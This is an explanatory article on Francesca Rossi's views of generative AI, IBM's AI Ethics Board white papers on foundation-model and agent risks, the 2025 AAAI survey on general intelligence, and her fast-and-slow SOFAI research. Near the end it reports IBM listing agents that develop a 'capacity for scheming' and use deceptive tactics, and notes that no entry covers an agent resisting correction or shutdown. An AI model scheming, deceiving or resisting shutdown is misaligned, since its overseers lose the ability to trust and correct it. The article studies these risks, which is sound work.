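# Francesca Rossi on generative AI and IBM's white paper on the risks of foundation models

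## Who Francesca Rossi is and what she says generative AI changed

Francesca Rossi is an Italian computer scientist who leads IBM's work on responsible AI and AI governance. She spent most of her career in Italian universities, moved to IBM in 2015, and was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a worldwide society of AI researchers, from 2022 to 2025. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, much of what she says in public has been about generative AI, which can produce text, images, code or other content as well as classify or predict. She was also one of two executive sponsors of a white paper in which IBM's AI Ethics Board listed the risks of such systems. The paper's wording is the board's rather than hers.

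### From constraint reasoning to an ethics board

Rossi says in the Future of Life Institute's short profile, *Francesca Rossi*, that she began in AI with her master's thesis in 1986, fascinated by the attempt to model human-like problem solving in machines. She took a doctorate at Pisa and was then a professor at Padua for 20 years. Her fields, according to IBM Research's *Francesca Rossi*, include constraint reasoning, which means finding a solution that satisfies a set of conditions, such as a timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once. She also works on preferences, on ways of combining what many people want into one decision, and on value alignment, which means making an AI system behave in accordance with intended human values. Much of this work starts from conditions, rankings and rules that someone has written down explicitly. The methods behind ChatGPT are quite different,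 which is useful context for her comments on what they lack.

Her interest in ethics came late, and she dates it to a sabbatical year at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute. She told ACM ByteCast (2024), a podcast of the Association for Computing Machinery, that she was the only computer scientist among about 50 fellows from the sciences, arts and humanities. That year she also joined the advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that was then organizing some of the early discussions of AI ethics. After the sabbatical she went to IBM instead of returning to Padua.

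There she started a discussion group across the company's divisions, which she remembers as "all over the place at the beginning". The group became a first version of the AI Ethics Board, which wrote principles and arranged partnerships but could not decide anything. A few years later IBM turned it into a body that makes binding decisions about what the company does. Early on, lawyers, marketers, researchers and product developers used the same words differently, so the first job was to write a glossary that everyone could accept. Rossi told ACM ByteCast that the central board was her idea, though she did not do the work alone. She said the point of centralising was that a company with offices all over the world should apply the same risk assessments and bias thresholds everywhere, whether or not local law requires them.

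IBM's company profile, *Francesca Rossi*, also credits her with forming the board and says she co-chairs it with IBM's Chief Privacy Officer. The World Economic Forum's newer biography, also titled *Francesca Rossi*, says she co-chairs "the IBM board on Responsible Tech", which appears to be the same body with a new name and a wider brief. The white paper uses the older name.

So Rossi speaks both as a researcher and as an employee of a company that sells AI governance products, sometimes on the same page. Rossi (2023), in *Come supportare un approccio responsabile all'Intelligenza Artificiale* ("How to support a responsible approach to AI"), a text for an inquiry by the Italian Chamber of Deputies, advised companies to adopt training, risk assessment and internal governance. Her example of good practice was watsonx, an IBM platform with separate components for data, AI and governance, all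 of which she called fundamental to a responsible AI solution. IBM gains if legislators and customers come to expect governance tools. Rossi was working on AI ethics years before watsonx existed, so the product can hardly explain her views. Still, while readers can check what she says about how AI works against the research literature, her judgement of what companies ought to buy or build needs support from someone with less commercial interest in the matter.

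### Language models, foundation models and hallucination

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and so produce language. The network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. During training, a program feeds it a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every word fragment). The program then adjusts the numbers to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable, and repeats this process an enormous number of times. To produce text, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text.

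Many large language models are also foundation models, meaning that they are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Rossi described them to the deputies as very general models that serve as a base for quickly building others that solve specific problems. Because training a model from scratch is expensive and adapting one is comparatively cheap, a retailer, a hospital and a ministry may all use tools built on the same model, and a fault in that model may appear in all of them. Rossi reported that IBM's customers were already using the technology to summarise internal documents, search by meaning rather than by keyword, and write content and code.

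Hallucination is output that is false but presented as if it were true. It arises from the way models are trained to predict text. The phrase "the capital of Australia is" should be followed by "Canberra", but "Sydney" appears near "Australia" in a great deal of text, so a model that hasn't learned the fact well may give "Sydney" a substantial probability. If the program picks "Sydney", the sentence will be as fluent as the correct one. Prediction alone doesn't check whether the sentence is true. Developers can reduce the problem by adding such checks, through further training or by letting the model search for documents.

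Rossi considers hallucination a limitation of current AI technology. She said on ACM ByteCast that researchers may overcome it by building the systems in different ways. Until then, she thinks a tool that makes factual mistakes can still be useful if its users know about the mistakes and check facts against other trusted sources.

In the same conversation, she made a related objection to testing these models on the bar exam or admission exams. Examiners designed those tests for human brains, and a machine with an almost unlimited and almost perfect memory can score well on them for reasons that would not apply to a person. Her objection is sound, within limits. A good score does show that the system can answer such questions, which may be all a law firm cares about, but it does not show that the system has the general competence we would expect of a person with the same score.

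### Three stages, each with its own troubles

Italy's Chamber of Deputies wanted to know how AI would affect the country. Rossi began her October 2023 text by telling the deputies that AI was not new, then divided its history into three stages.

In the first, known as symbolic AI, researchers told the machine which steps to follow to solve a problem. She wrote that this worked well in many settings but was too inflexible to work outside very controlled ones. For example, a program for granting loans might contain the rule that an applicant needs a certain income and no recent defaults. Anyone can read the rule and argue with it, but the program has no rule for applicants whose circumstances its programmers didn't imagine.

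In the second stage, the machine learns from data. Instead of writing the rule, developers supply thousands of past cases, and a learning procedure finds patterns that connect applicants to outcomes. Rossi credits this with making AI better at interpreting its surroundings, and with better and more personalised decisions. It also brought problems that were mostly absent from the first stage. The data are often about people, which raises questions of privacy and of who controls the data. If past loan officers turned down one group unfairly, the system can reproduce and even amplify that bias. The pattern is spread across many numbers, so it is hard to say why a particular applicant was refused. Attackers can also degrade the system's performance.

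Generative models make up the third stage. Recent deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) let AI create content as well as interpret it. It also let AI handle human language almost perfectly "from the syntactic point of view", though a grammatical sentence can still be false. Rossi says generative AI widens all the concerns of the second stage and adds new ones: dangerous content, false but plausible content, and problems with sensitive or copyrighted data. She also expected larger effects on work, education, creative activity and democracy. IBM's later white paper similarly sorts risks into those that generative AI leaves unchanged, those it amplifies and those that are new.

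This history is somewhat simplified. Researchers were already building networks that learned from examples in the 1950s, when rule-based programs were also new, and working software never stopped using rules. Her stages better describe which approach dominated at each time. That was probably enough for the deputies, because her argument depends on the claim that every gain in flexibility made systems somewhat harder to control and explain, not on the dates. The simplified history is about right on that point.

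Rossi partly explained why the old problems grew in a conversation on the London Futurists podcast in the first half of 2023, which Calum Chace, a writer on AI and co-host of the show, later summarised. She said developers of earlier systems trained them on more heavily curated data sets, so they could at least try to minimise the bias, whereas developers of generative models take in as much of the internet as they can get. With a table of 50,000 loan applications, an analyst can count how many came from women, compare the refusal rates and correct the sample before training. Nobody can do the equivalent for a large fraction of everything ever posted online. Developers do filter such text and adjust the model's behaviour after training, but no person has read the material they are working on.

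"At least try" is the right strength for this claim, because curated data were never clean. Rossi told ACM ByteCast that researchers later discovered problems in ImageNet, the image collection that gave them a common benchmark for image recognition. They could find those problems because the collection was finite, labelled and open to inspection. With web-scale training, developers mainly lost a practical way to look for bias.

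By 2024 she was also sorting the risks by their cause. Some, like hallucination, come from the limits of the technology. Others come from what people choose to do with it, such as making deepfakes to sway an election, handing in essays without having learned anything, or fully automating a decision that a human should have overseen. In her own field, she said, some people at AAAI were using these tools to write parts of their papers and even parts of their reviews of other people's papers. This division cuts across the three stages, and it is arguably more useful to anyone who has to act, because better engineering may fix hallucination, while deepfakes become more harmful as the technology improves.

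### The letters of spring 2023

Rossi was in her first year or so as AAAI president when the argument about AI risk became public. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. They wanted the laboratories to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop voluntarily. A week later Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and by 5 May there were 27,565.

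That spring, nineteen current, future and former presidents of the AAAI signed a letter of their own, with Rossi's name first, and stated that they spoke for themselves and not for their institutions. They offered a "balanced perspective", listing first the benefits, from cancer screening to the structures of hundreds of thousands of proteins, and then their concerns about errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, new tools for bad actors, and jobs. They asked for more research, regulation of applications, and access for university researchers to the companies' models. The last request would have suited many of the signatories, most of whom had spent their careers in universities. They did not ask for a pause or mention extinction or losing control of AI. Their concerns are close to those Rossi listed for the Italian deputies that October, but because nineteen people signed the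 letter, its wording can't be attributed to her alone.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published the third text, its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no measures, which made it easier to sign. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed it, although he had criticized the pause letter for lacking technical nuance, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

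Rossi certainly signed the AAAI letter, but she probably signed neither the Future of Life Institute's letter nor the extinction statement. The institute's May 2023 list of about a hundred prominent signatories does not include her, although she sat on its scientific advisory board and would have been a natural name to feature. She is also absent from the many hundreds of names displayed under the extinction statement. Neither absence is conclusive, because the institute listed only a sample of its letter's 27,565 signatories and the statement's list continues beyond the names shown.

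If so, neither her AAAI presidency nor her job at IBM fully explains it. Bart Selman, her predecessor as AAAI president, signed all three texts. Grady Booch, an IBM Fellow like Rossi, signed the pause letter, and two other IBM employees signed the extinction statement. But as sitting president and IBM's public voice on AI ethics, Rossi has less freedom than any of them, and her absence may reflect caution as much as disagreement.

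In those months she spoke about other things, and Chace's summary of the podcast mentions neither the pause nor extinction. She thought it good that millions of people had tried ChatGPT and seen what generative AI could do. She asked people, especially those who know how AI works, not to talk about these systems as if they understood the world or were already approaching human intelligence. She also hoped that progress on the familiar problems of bias, privacy and transparency would teach researchers something about the larger problem of keeping very advanced AI, including superintelligence, aligned with human values.

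## The IBM white paper and its list of risks

The AI Ethics Board's main statement on generative AI is IBM's *Foundation models* (2024), a white paper of just under 30 pages, about a quarter of which is a table of risks. Rossi sponsored it with Christina Montgomery, IBM's Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, and the board thanks 25 other contributors by name. IBM first issued the paper in 2023, revised it in February 2024 and publicised it on the 22nd of that month (IBM, 2024). The revision added at least one example, a ban on robocalls with AI-generated voices that the US Federal Communications Commission had announced that month. The board still called the text a first version and promised to expand it.

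IBM wrote the white paper mainly for companies that build on foundation models or buy tools that do. The summary opens with an IBM survey in which organisations named the worries holding back their investment, most often cybersecurity (57%), privacy (51%) and accuracy (47%). The business readership probably explains why more than half the rows in the table include a warning that "business entities" could face fines, damaged reputations or similar trouble.

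### Forty-nine risks, sorted twice

Each risk has two labels, one for its origin and one for where it arises. Traditional risks are familiar from earlier AI, amplified risks are familiar ones that foundation models make worse, and new risks come with the ability to generate content. Input risks involve whatever goes into a model, from training data to a user's prompt, while output risks involve what the model produces and what people do with it. A remaining group, which the board calls challenges, covers wider matters such as legal liability, jobs and the environment.

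| | Traditional | Amplified | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 |
| Output | 1 | 4 | 12 | 17 |
| Challenges | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Total | 8 | 18 | 23 | 49 |

Most of the traditional risks concern training data, such as the risk that an attacker will slip corrupted examples into it. About half of the new risks concern output, which is roughly what one would expect because generative AI is new in its ability to produce content.

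The totals mean little beyond that, because they depend on how finely the board divided the risks into rows. Four kinds of attack through prompts share a single row, while the ownership of AI-generated content and the intellectual property rights in it have one each. The labels also depend on judgement. By February 2025, IBM had changed two risks from new to amplified in its *AI risk atlas*, the online successor to the table: models exposing personal information, and uncertainty over who is legally responsible for a model.

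### Hallucination

The board labels hallucination a new risk. It worries that users will believe false output and copy it into other documents, where it will mislead more people. In its example, a lawyer working on an aviation injury claim used ChatGPT for research and put invented cases and quotations into a brief for a federal court. When he asked ChatGPT whether the cases were fake, he was told that they were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases. He didn't look, and the court sanctioned him. The example illustrates over-reliance, which has its own row in the table, equally well.

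Hallucination was still common in late 2025. Brodsky's IBM article *Can we trust the machines?* reports a study by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, which found that nearly half of major AI assistants' answers about current events misrepresented facts or fabricated citations. Researchers at Cambridge found factual errors or unsupported claims in nearly a third of the scientific abstracts that large models had written. Neither figure is a general hallucination rate, because both studies count faulty sourcing as well as false statements, and news is hard for models because much of it happens after their training ends. The models have improved since. Still, a company that used an assistant for news summaries in 2025 had good reason to check its output.

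Pin-Yu Chen, an IBM researcher whom Brodsky interviewed, thinks developers can reduce such errors but never eliminate them, because models work by predicting probable words. He also blames developers for rewarding guesses. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know", so training for a high score encourages guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and "I don't know" scores higher. Guessing then raises the average score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Developers can change the scoring, so this cause is easier to address than the reliance on prediction.

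### Bias, in three rows

Bias appears in the table once under each label. Data bias, meaning historical, representational or societal bias in the training data, is labeled amplified. In the board's medical example, an AI system can widen the gap in care if minority patients are scarce in the data or if the data record care that was already unequal. Foundation models amplify this old problem through the scale of their training data and their reuse in many products.

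The white paper labels output bias, in which generated content represents some group unfairly, as a new risk. Lensa, an app that turned users' photographs into "Magic Avatars", gave some of them sexualised and racialised portraits. A loan-scoring program could not have done that, since it produced only a score. Still, the label "new" seems slightly overstated, because translation programs were already rendering gender-neutral sentences with male doctors and female nurses before ChatGPT.

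The board classes decision bias as a traditional risk, which makes sense if the harm comes from a decision about a person, because officials and banks have long used scores in such decisions. But the board defines the risk in two ways. In the main table, a human makes the unfair decision using the model's output, while in the list of examples the model makes it. The example is the 2018 Gender Shades study, which found that commercial face-analysis systems, including IBM's, misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women up to 35% of the time and that of lighter-skinned men no more than 1% of the time. The board was fair to include its own company's failure, but the study measured software errors and involved no human decision, so it fits only the second definition.

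The difference matters in court. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, is suing the software company Workday, alleging that its AI screening tools discriminate against older applicants, among others. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the age claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action. The judge decided who may join the suit but left open whether the software discriminates. A company that associates decision bias only with its human staff could easily overlook a tool that filters applicants before any recruiter sees them.

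Rossi puts more weight on the people who build the systems. In an undated interview, Techopedia's *AI and Ethics*, she said that bias can enter at every step from training to testing, and that machines may be biased "because we humans are biased", often without knowing it. She recommended diverse teams whose members can notice one another's blind spots. That should help with the choices developers make, but less with patterns that nobody on the team can see, and she also said that training data may contain correlations people don't notice.

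### Intellectual property

The board's list separately covers four points at which a company can run into intellectual property trouble. First, terms of service, licences or copyright may restrict the use of training data. The board cites the lawsuit in which The New York Times accused OpenAI and Microsoft of using millions of its articles to train chatbots. Second, a provider may store users' prompts and use them for retraining. The example is a Samsung employee who accidentally leaked internal source code to ChatGPT. Third, a model may produce something too close to a protected work. The fourth point is ownership of the output. A picture made with the image generator Midjourney won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair, but the US Copyright Office refused to protect it because no human was its author.

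In early 2024 the board called much of this law "largely unsettled". American courts settled some of it in 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a suit by authors against the maker of the chatbot Claude, Judge William Alsup ruled in June that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that downloading pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, to settle the claims over the pirated copies. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, Kadrey v. Meta, but only because the authors had presented too little evidence that the model harmed the market for their books. He added that training on protected works without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances.

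These were rulings by trial judges, which do not bind other courts, and a settlement sets no precedent. But they support the board's choice to give separate rows in its table to how a developer acquires data, where the data came from and what rights the developer has to use them, because the expensive mistake in Bartz was in how the developer acquired the data. The law on ownership changed less. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The plaintiff was Stephen Thaler, the scientist whose attempts to patent an AI system's drinks holder and emergency light are among the board's examples.

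Rossi told Techopedia that data belong to whoever created them, not whoever uses them. She gave the example of IBM, which does not reuse one client's data and insights for other clients. Applied to training data, the principle would favour authors over developers, and would go further than Alsup did when he let a developer train on books it had bought without asking their authors. Rossi did not take it that far in the interview.

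### What the mitigations can catch

The board recommends nine guardrails and reports no test of any of them. Five deal most directly with the risks above.

Factsheets are standard forms on which developers record a model's data, purpose and possible harms. They help buyers avoid using a model for a purpose it wasn't meant for and make it easier to assign responsibility afterwards. They don't change how the model behaves, and a buyer can't fill in what the developer keeps secret. The board itself quotes the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI withheld details of the training data.

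Data filtering removes hate speech, biased language and profanity before training. It can catch slurs, but it can't easily detect bias that comes from missing medical records or from thousands of harmless sentences in which the surgeon is a man. Filtering also does little to prevent hallucination, since a model trained only on true sentences can still combine them into a false one.

In domain adaptation, developers tune a model to one industry to make its answers more relevant there. A model tuned for law is less likely to drift into medical advice, but it can still invent a court case, perhaps more convincingly than a general model would.

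Human review would have saved the lawyer if he had looked up the cases. It is the only one of the nine that the board describes as finding and correcting errors in finished output, but it depends on reviewers knowing when to be suspicious. The white paper cites a Stanford study in which programmers with AI assistants wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure. Chen says of text that the better models sound, "the less we can tell when they're wrong".

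An ethics review before a project goes ahead can stop a bad idea. In one of the board's examples, an online support service used GPT-3 to help write messages to about 4,000 people without telling them, which a review might well have prevented. Catching failures that appear only after launch requires monitoring, which the board assigns mostly to IBM software.

A good deal of this part of the paper is about IBM's products. The board names the three components of watsonx and a monitoring tool called Watson OpenScale, and two of the nine guardrails are IBM Consulting and IBM's own design method. Rossi herself told Techopedia that technology companies tend to respond to a technology problem by proposing more technology, when the harder task is to change how developers think. When asked later in the interview what businesses should do, she began with watsonx. The tools may work well, but readers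 can't tell from the white paper.

### What the list leaves out

The board does not rank the risks by likelihood or severity. A chatbot swearing and "dangerous use", defined as using a model with the sole intention of harming people, each have a row. The only concern listed for dangerous use is that businesses could face fines, reputational harm, disruption and legal consequences, with no mention of the victims. IBM later rewrote the entry to explain that models may have learned harmful information from public text and need careful evaluation for it.

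The list has no entry for loss of human control over an AI system. The nearest title, "Impact on Human Agency", concerns misinformation and manipulation. The value alignment category doesn't cover it either. There the board lists hallucination, toxic output, dangerous advice and badly prepared training data. This grouping is defensible in a broad sense, since people do want AI to be truthful and polite, and Rossi told Techopedia that hallucinations can also produce content out of line with particular values. But researchers who worry about control usually use "misalignment" to mean that a system pursues the wrong goal, perhaps very competently. IBM seems to have partly reconsidered the grouping, since by February 2025 its online atlas listed hallucination under robustness, though toxic output stayed under value alignment.

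The best defence of the paper is that the board wrote it for firms deploying the models of 2023, which mostly answered questions and drafted text, and those firms needed a checklist for their lawyers and product managers. Leaving the risks unranked also makes some sense, because their importance depends on how a model is used. Rossi compared recommending a film with recommending therapy for a patient, which the same foundation model may do with very different risks. This is a better excuse for the missing ranking than for the missing tests, because the board didn't need to know every customer's plans to report how often a filter or a reviewer catches an error.

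### The Risk Atlas and the paper on agents

IBM turned the table into the AI Risk Atlas, a public website with a page for each risk. It also used the list in a product, watsonx.governance. IBM's *Expanding on ethical considerations of foundation models* explains that customers can answer a questionnaire about a planned use and have the relevant risks copied into a profile for assessment.

It also became a research project. In *AI Risk Atlas*, Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) credit the board's paper as the foundation and admit that people were finding new risks faster than anyone could measure or understand them. In response, they offer free tools called Risk Atlas Nexus. A user describes an application, a language model selects the relevant risks, and a database links those risks to detection software and recommended actions. The tools also match risks on IBM's list to those on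 other organisations' lists. This comes closer to the ranking that the white paper lacks, although the model selects risks by relevance rather than by probability or harm. Someone still needs to check for risks the model missed.

By July 2025 Bagehorn and colleagues counted 95 risks, nearly twice as many as the white paper. Part of the growth came from dividing risks more finely, as when the single row on attacks through prompts became nine entries. Another 22 entries belong to a new category for AI agents, systems that choose and carry out actions as well as producing text. The list is still much shorter than MIT's collection, which has 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), another catalogue, rates IBM's "among the most operationally serious of the published frameworks". It adds that IBM's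 list is awkward to use for legal compliance because it sorts risks by stage of development, while regulators sort them by kind of harm. This assessment is not fully independent, since IBM's tools include the Eticas taxonomy.

The agent entries match the Ethics Board's next white paper, IBM's *AI agents* (2025), of which Rossi was one of five co-chairs and executive sponsors. Dalen (2025) compares agents with ordinary assistants in a set of IBM slides, *Agentic AI*. Asked to book a flight to a conference, an ordinary assistant requests the airports and dates and offers three options. An agent looks up the conference, reads the user's calendar and buys the ticket. If it gets the date wrong, it books the wrong flight instead of only giving a wrong answer. The board calls a related fault "function-calling hallucination", in which the agent calls the wrong tool, or the right tool with the wrong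 details.

The list now includes misaligned action. The board says agents may apply learned goals inappropriately in new situations, or develop a "capacity for scheming" and use deceptive tactics. This is much closer to what safety researchers mean by misalignment than anything in the 2024 table. The board labels the risk "amplified", but the paper is supposed to list only risks that are new or that amplify those in the earlier table, which had nothing like it. The label makes more sense historically, because researchers had seen simple AI agents pursue the wrong goals long before language models. IBM's *Misaligned actions risk for AI*, the atlas page of May 2025, explains why this matters in a single sentence, which says that such actions "can adversely impact or harm people".

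The board's paper presents autonomy mainly as a cause of other risks. Agents can act without continuous human oversight, and some of their actions can't be undone. Dalen's slides list "unsupervised autonomy" as a risk in itself. IBM's atlas page *AI agents' impact on human agency risk for AI* also warns that agents might shift decisions and control from humans to machines. IBM is referring there to people losing a meaningful part in decisions, which could happen even with perfectly obedient agents. There is still no entry for an agent that resists correction or shutdown.

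One reason may be that IBM's researchers thought such a danger was distant. Around the start of 2025, Kush Varshney, another of the paper's sponsors, discussed runaway superintelligence with Gomstyn and Jonker in *New ethics risks courtesy of AI agents?* He said "We're closer, but we're still far away," and named inappropriate emails and machines that start or stop unexpectedly as more imminent problems. Agents have become far more capable since then, so his estimate needs revisiting.

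The new safeguards suit the dangers he named. IBM's consultants give each agent only the tools its task requires, run it with the permissions of the person using it, and record its actions. To catch agents stuck in a loop, they also track elapsed time and failed attempts. Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, whether it has bad goals or makes mistakes. But they do not stop it from misusing the access it has, and the board lists scheming as a risk without describing a test for it.

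## The 2025 AAAI report and Rossi's doubts about general intelligence

IBM's lists cover what can go wrong when companies use today's models. As president of the AAAI, Rossi also asked fellow researchers the more speculative question of whether the methods behind these models could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, although researchers have no agreed definition. Most respondents doubted that scaling, which means using more data, more computing power and larger models without changing the basic method, would be enough. Rossi doubts it too, for her own reasons, and results from 2026 support one part of her argument but weaken another.

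### The panel and the people who answered

Rossi announced the report at the AAAI conference in early 2025, at the end of her presidency. Its 17 chapters, which Smith (2025) lists in *Report on the future of AI research*, range from reasoning and factuality to hardware, geopolitics and AGI. Rossi writes in her introduction (AAAI, 2025) that she selected 24 experienced researchers and worked with them from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly in monthly calls. Fifteen more people helped with single chapters, including Yoshua Bengio and Google's Peter Norvig on AGI. Most panel members worked at universities and a few at companies such as Microsoft and Sony, but none came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

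The report's conclusions are easy to misattribute. The panel wrote the chapters, but the percentages come from a separate survey of the AAAI community. Of the 475 people who responded, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. Just over half (53%) were in North America, and about a fifth were students. Rossi signed only the introduction, which contains no forecast about AGI.

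The most quoted result is that 76% of respondents thought scaling was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, as The Decoder reported in *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Fortune (2025) quotes the survey's wording as "scaling up current approaches". Live Science, in *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, changed this to scaling up large language models, which is not quite the same. By early 2025, current approaches also included reasoning models, which developers train by trial and error to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Some respondents may have had these in mind, while others may have been thinking of a larger chatbot.

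Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported that 79% of respondents said current public perceptions of AI's capabilities do not match the reality of research and development, and 90% said the mismatch hinders research. Most reporters took this to mean that the public overestimates AI, though the survey's statement could also mean that the public underestimates it. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who chaired the chapter on public perceptions, thinks the public overestimates AI. But Henry Kautz, who chaired the chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems, and that perception lags the technology by a year or two.

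The 475 respondents could choose their topics, so not all of them answered every question. According to AAAI, slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies). In the ethics chapter, figures such as 58.75% and 49.38% match 94 and 79 people out of 160, which suggests that 160 people answered. The 76% figure therefore probably describes a few hundred people at most, who cared enough about AGI to pick the topic. Self-selection alone can't easily explain so large a majority, so the result is good evidence that doubt about scaling was common among academic AI researchers in early 2025. It is much weaker evidence about researchers at the companies that were doing the scaling.

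The majority could be wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, and that their answers change a lot with the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that they would be able to do every occupation only by 2116. Yet machines that outperformed people at every task would seem able to do every occupation too.

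According to The Decoder, 70% of respondents opposed halting research until full safety mechanisms exist, although 82% thought that any AGI developed by a private company should be under public control. The AI researcher Teun van der Weij highlighted that 77% preferred to design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly.

### Patterns without concepts

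Rossi gave her own reasons in an interview that Brodsky published in IBM's in-house magazine in early 2025 as *Beyond big models*. She argues that neural networks learn statistical patterns but don't inherently understand the concepts behind them, so they can produce a sentence that sounds right without understanding what it means.

Her evidence is their uneven ability. She said some models could already solve mathematical olympiad problems at gold-medal level but failed at arithmetic that any schoolchild could do. Multiplication shows how this can happen. Suppose someone asks a model to give the answer to 4,387 × 6,912 straight away. The model has probably never seen this product. It may well have learned that a number ending in 7 times a number ending in 2 gives a number ending in 4, and that the answer should be around 30 million. It can then get the first and last digits of the answer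 (30,322,944) right and the middle ones wrong. A child who has learned long multiplication has a procedure that works for any two numbers.

She traces hallucination to the same cause. A model with no explicit structure for logic has nothing to stop it from completing a pattern with something false. A larger network learns more patterns but still lacks that structure, so developers have to add explicit reasoning. "To get anywhere near AGI, models need to truly understand, not just predict," she told Brodsky.

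The weak step in this argument is the inference from uneven ability to missing concepts. Rossi is cautious about what passing the bar exam shows about a machine, and the same caution should apply to failures. A child who can't multiply probably doesn't understand numbers, but a model that gets the middle digits of a product wrong may just be bad at doing many small steps at once. It may do better when it can write the steps down, as reasoning models do.

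Her account of hallucination is right about some errors and not others. Logic can catch a contradiction, such as an answer that gives a patient's age as 40 and her birth date as last year. It can't catch the false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia unless the system has a trustworthy list of capitals. In the factuality chapter of the AAAI report, Kautz describes both kinds of remedy. Developers can have a system retrieve documents before it answers, or have a program check the answer against written rules and reject anything that conflicts with them. Amazon's cloud business was already offering this kind of rule checking. Kautz still called factuality "far from solved", because in December 2024 the best models correctly answered fewer than half the questions in a deliberately difficult test of simple facts.

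Many survey respondents shared her conclusion. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% thought neural networks alone were insufficient for AGI. In the reasoning chapter, 61.8% estimated that a system with human-level reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning built on explicit rules and logic. The 61.8% figure is less reliable than it looks, because only a little over half the sample answered on reasoning, so about a third of all respondents gave this estimate. Nobody has defined how to measure what share of a system is symbolic, either.

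Rossi is also wary of the term AGI. She told Brodsky that people mean different things by it, and that "if AGI implies replacement, we believe AI should augment human intelligence, not replace it". Her objection is about what AI is for, so it would stand even if scaling worked perfectly. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist whose work inspired her research, however, told her in CERN's podcast *Fast and slow AI* that he found it hard to imagine anything in the domain of intelligence for which humans are essential.

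### A fast solver and a slow one

Kahneman distinguished fast, intuitive thinking, such as recognising a face, from slow, deliberate thinking, such as filling in a tax return. In her 2024 talk *Thinking fast and slow in AI*, Rossi said her research is based on the premise that AI trained on data, which includes generative AI, has the fast kind but lacks the slow kind.

She and her colleagues had proposed a remedy in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021), a design called SOFAI, for "slow and fast AI". It has fast solvers that rely on past experience, slow solvers that reason about the problem in front of them, and a controller that chooses between them. The researchers call the controller metacognitive because it assesses the system's own thinking.

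Suppose a robot has to cross a grid while avoiding certain squares. The fast solver proposes a move based on earlier trips and gives its confidence level. The controller decides whether to accept the move or call the slow solver, which would plan a route properly. In *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022), that decision depends on the fast solver's confidence, the time available, the resources the slow solver would probably use and the expected reward from each solver. The researchers don't assume that the slow solver is always better. In the abstract for her talk, Rossi (2024) reported that SOFAI made better decisions than either solver alone in grid navigation and planning.

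Other researchers have since built versions with a clearer division of labour. Yan, Fabiano and Abate (2026), in *Dual Process Motion Planning*, pair a small neural network that steers a simulated robot with slower mathematical planners. The controller accepts the network's route only if it reaches the goal without a collision. Otherwise it calls a planner, and the network later trains on the planner's successful routes, so that over time it should need less help. (Fabiano had worked on SOFAI with Rossi.)

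### The experiment with language models

Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tried the design on language models in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*. The fast solver was Granite 3.3, an IBM model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The slow solver was a reasoning model of the same size from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

One task was graph colouring. The model gets a set of points, some joined by lines, and has to colour them with a limited number of colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Timetabling has the same structure if the points are exams, the colours are time slots and a line joins any two exams that share a student. A short program scores each attempt by computing the share of lines that join points of different colours. If a graph has 12 lines and two join points of the same colour,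 the score is 10/12, or 0.83, and only a score of 1 counts as solved. The program sends the fast model a list of the pairs that clash, and the model tries again, up to 15 times in the longest runs. If it still fails or stops improving, the controller passes the problem to the reasoning model.

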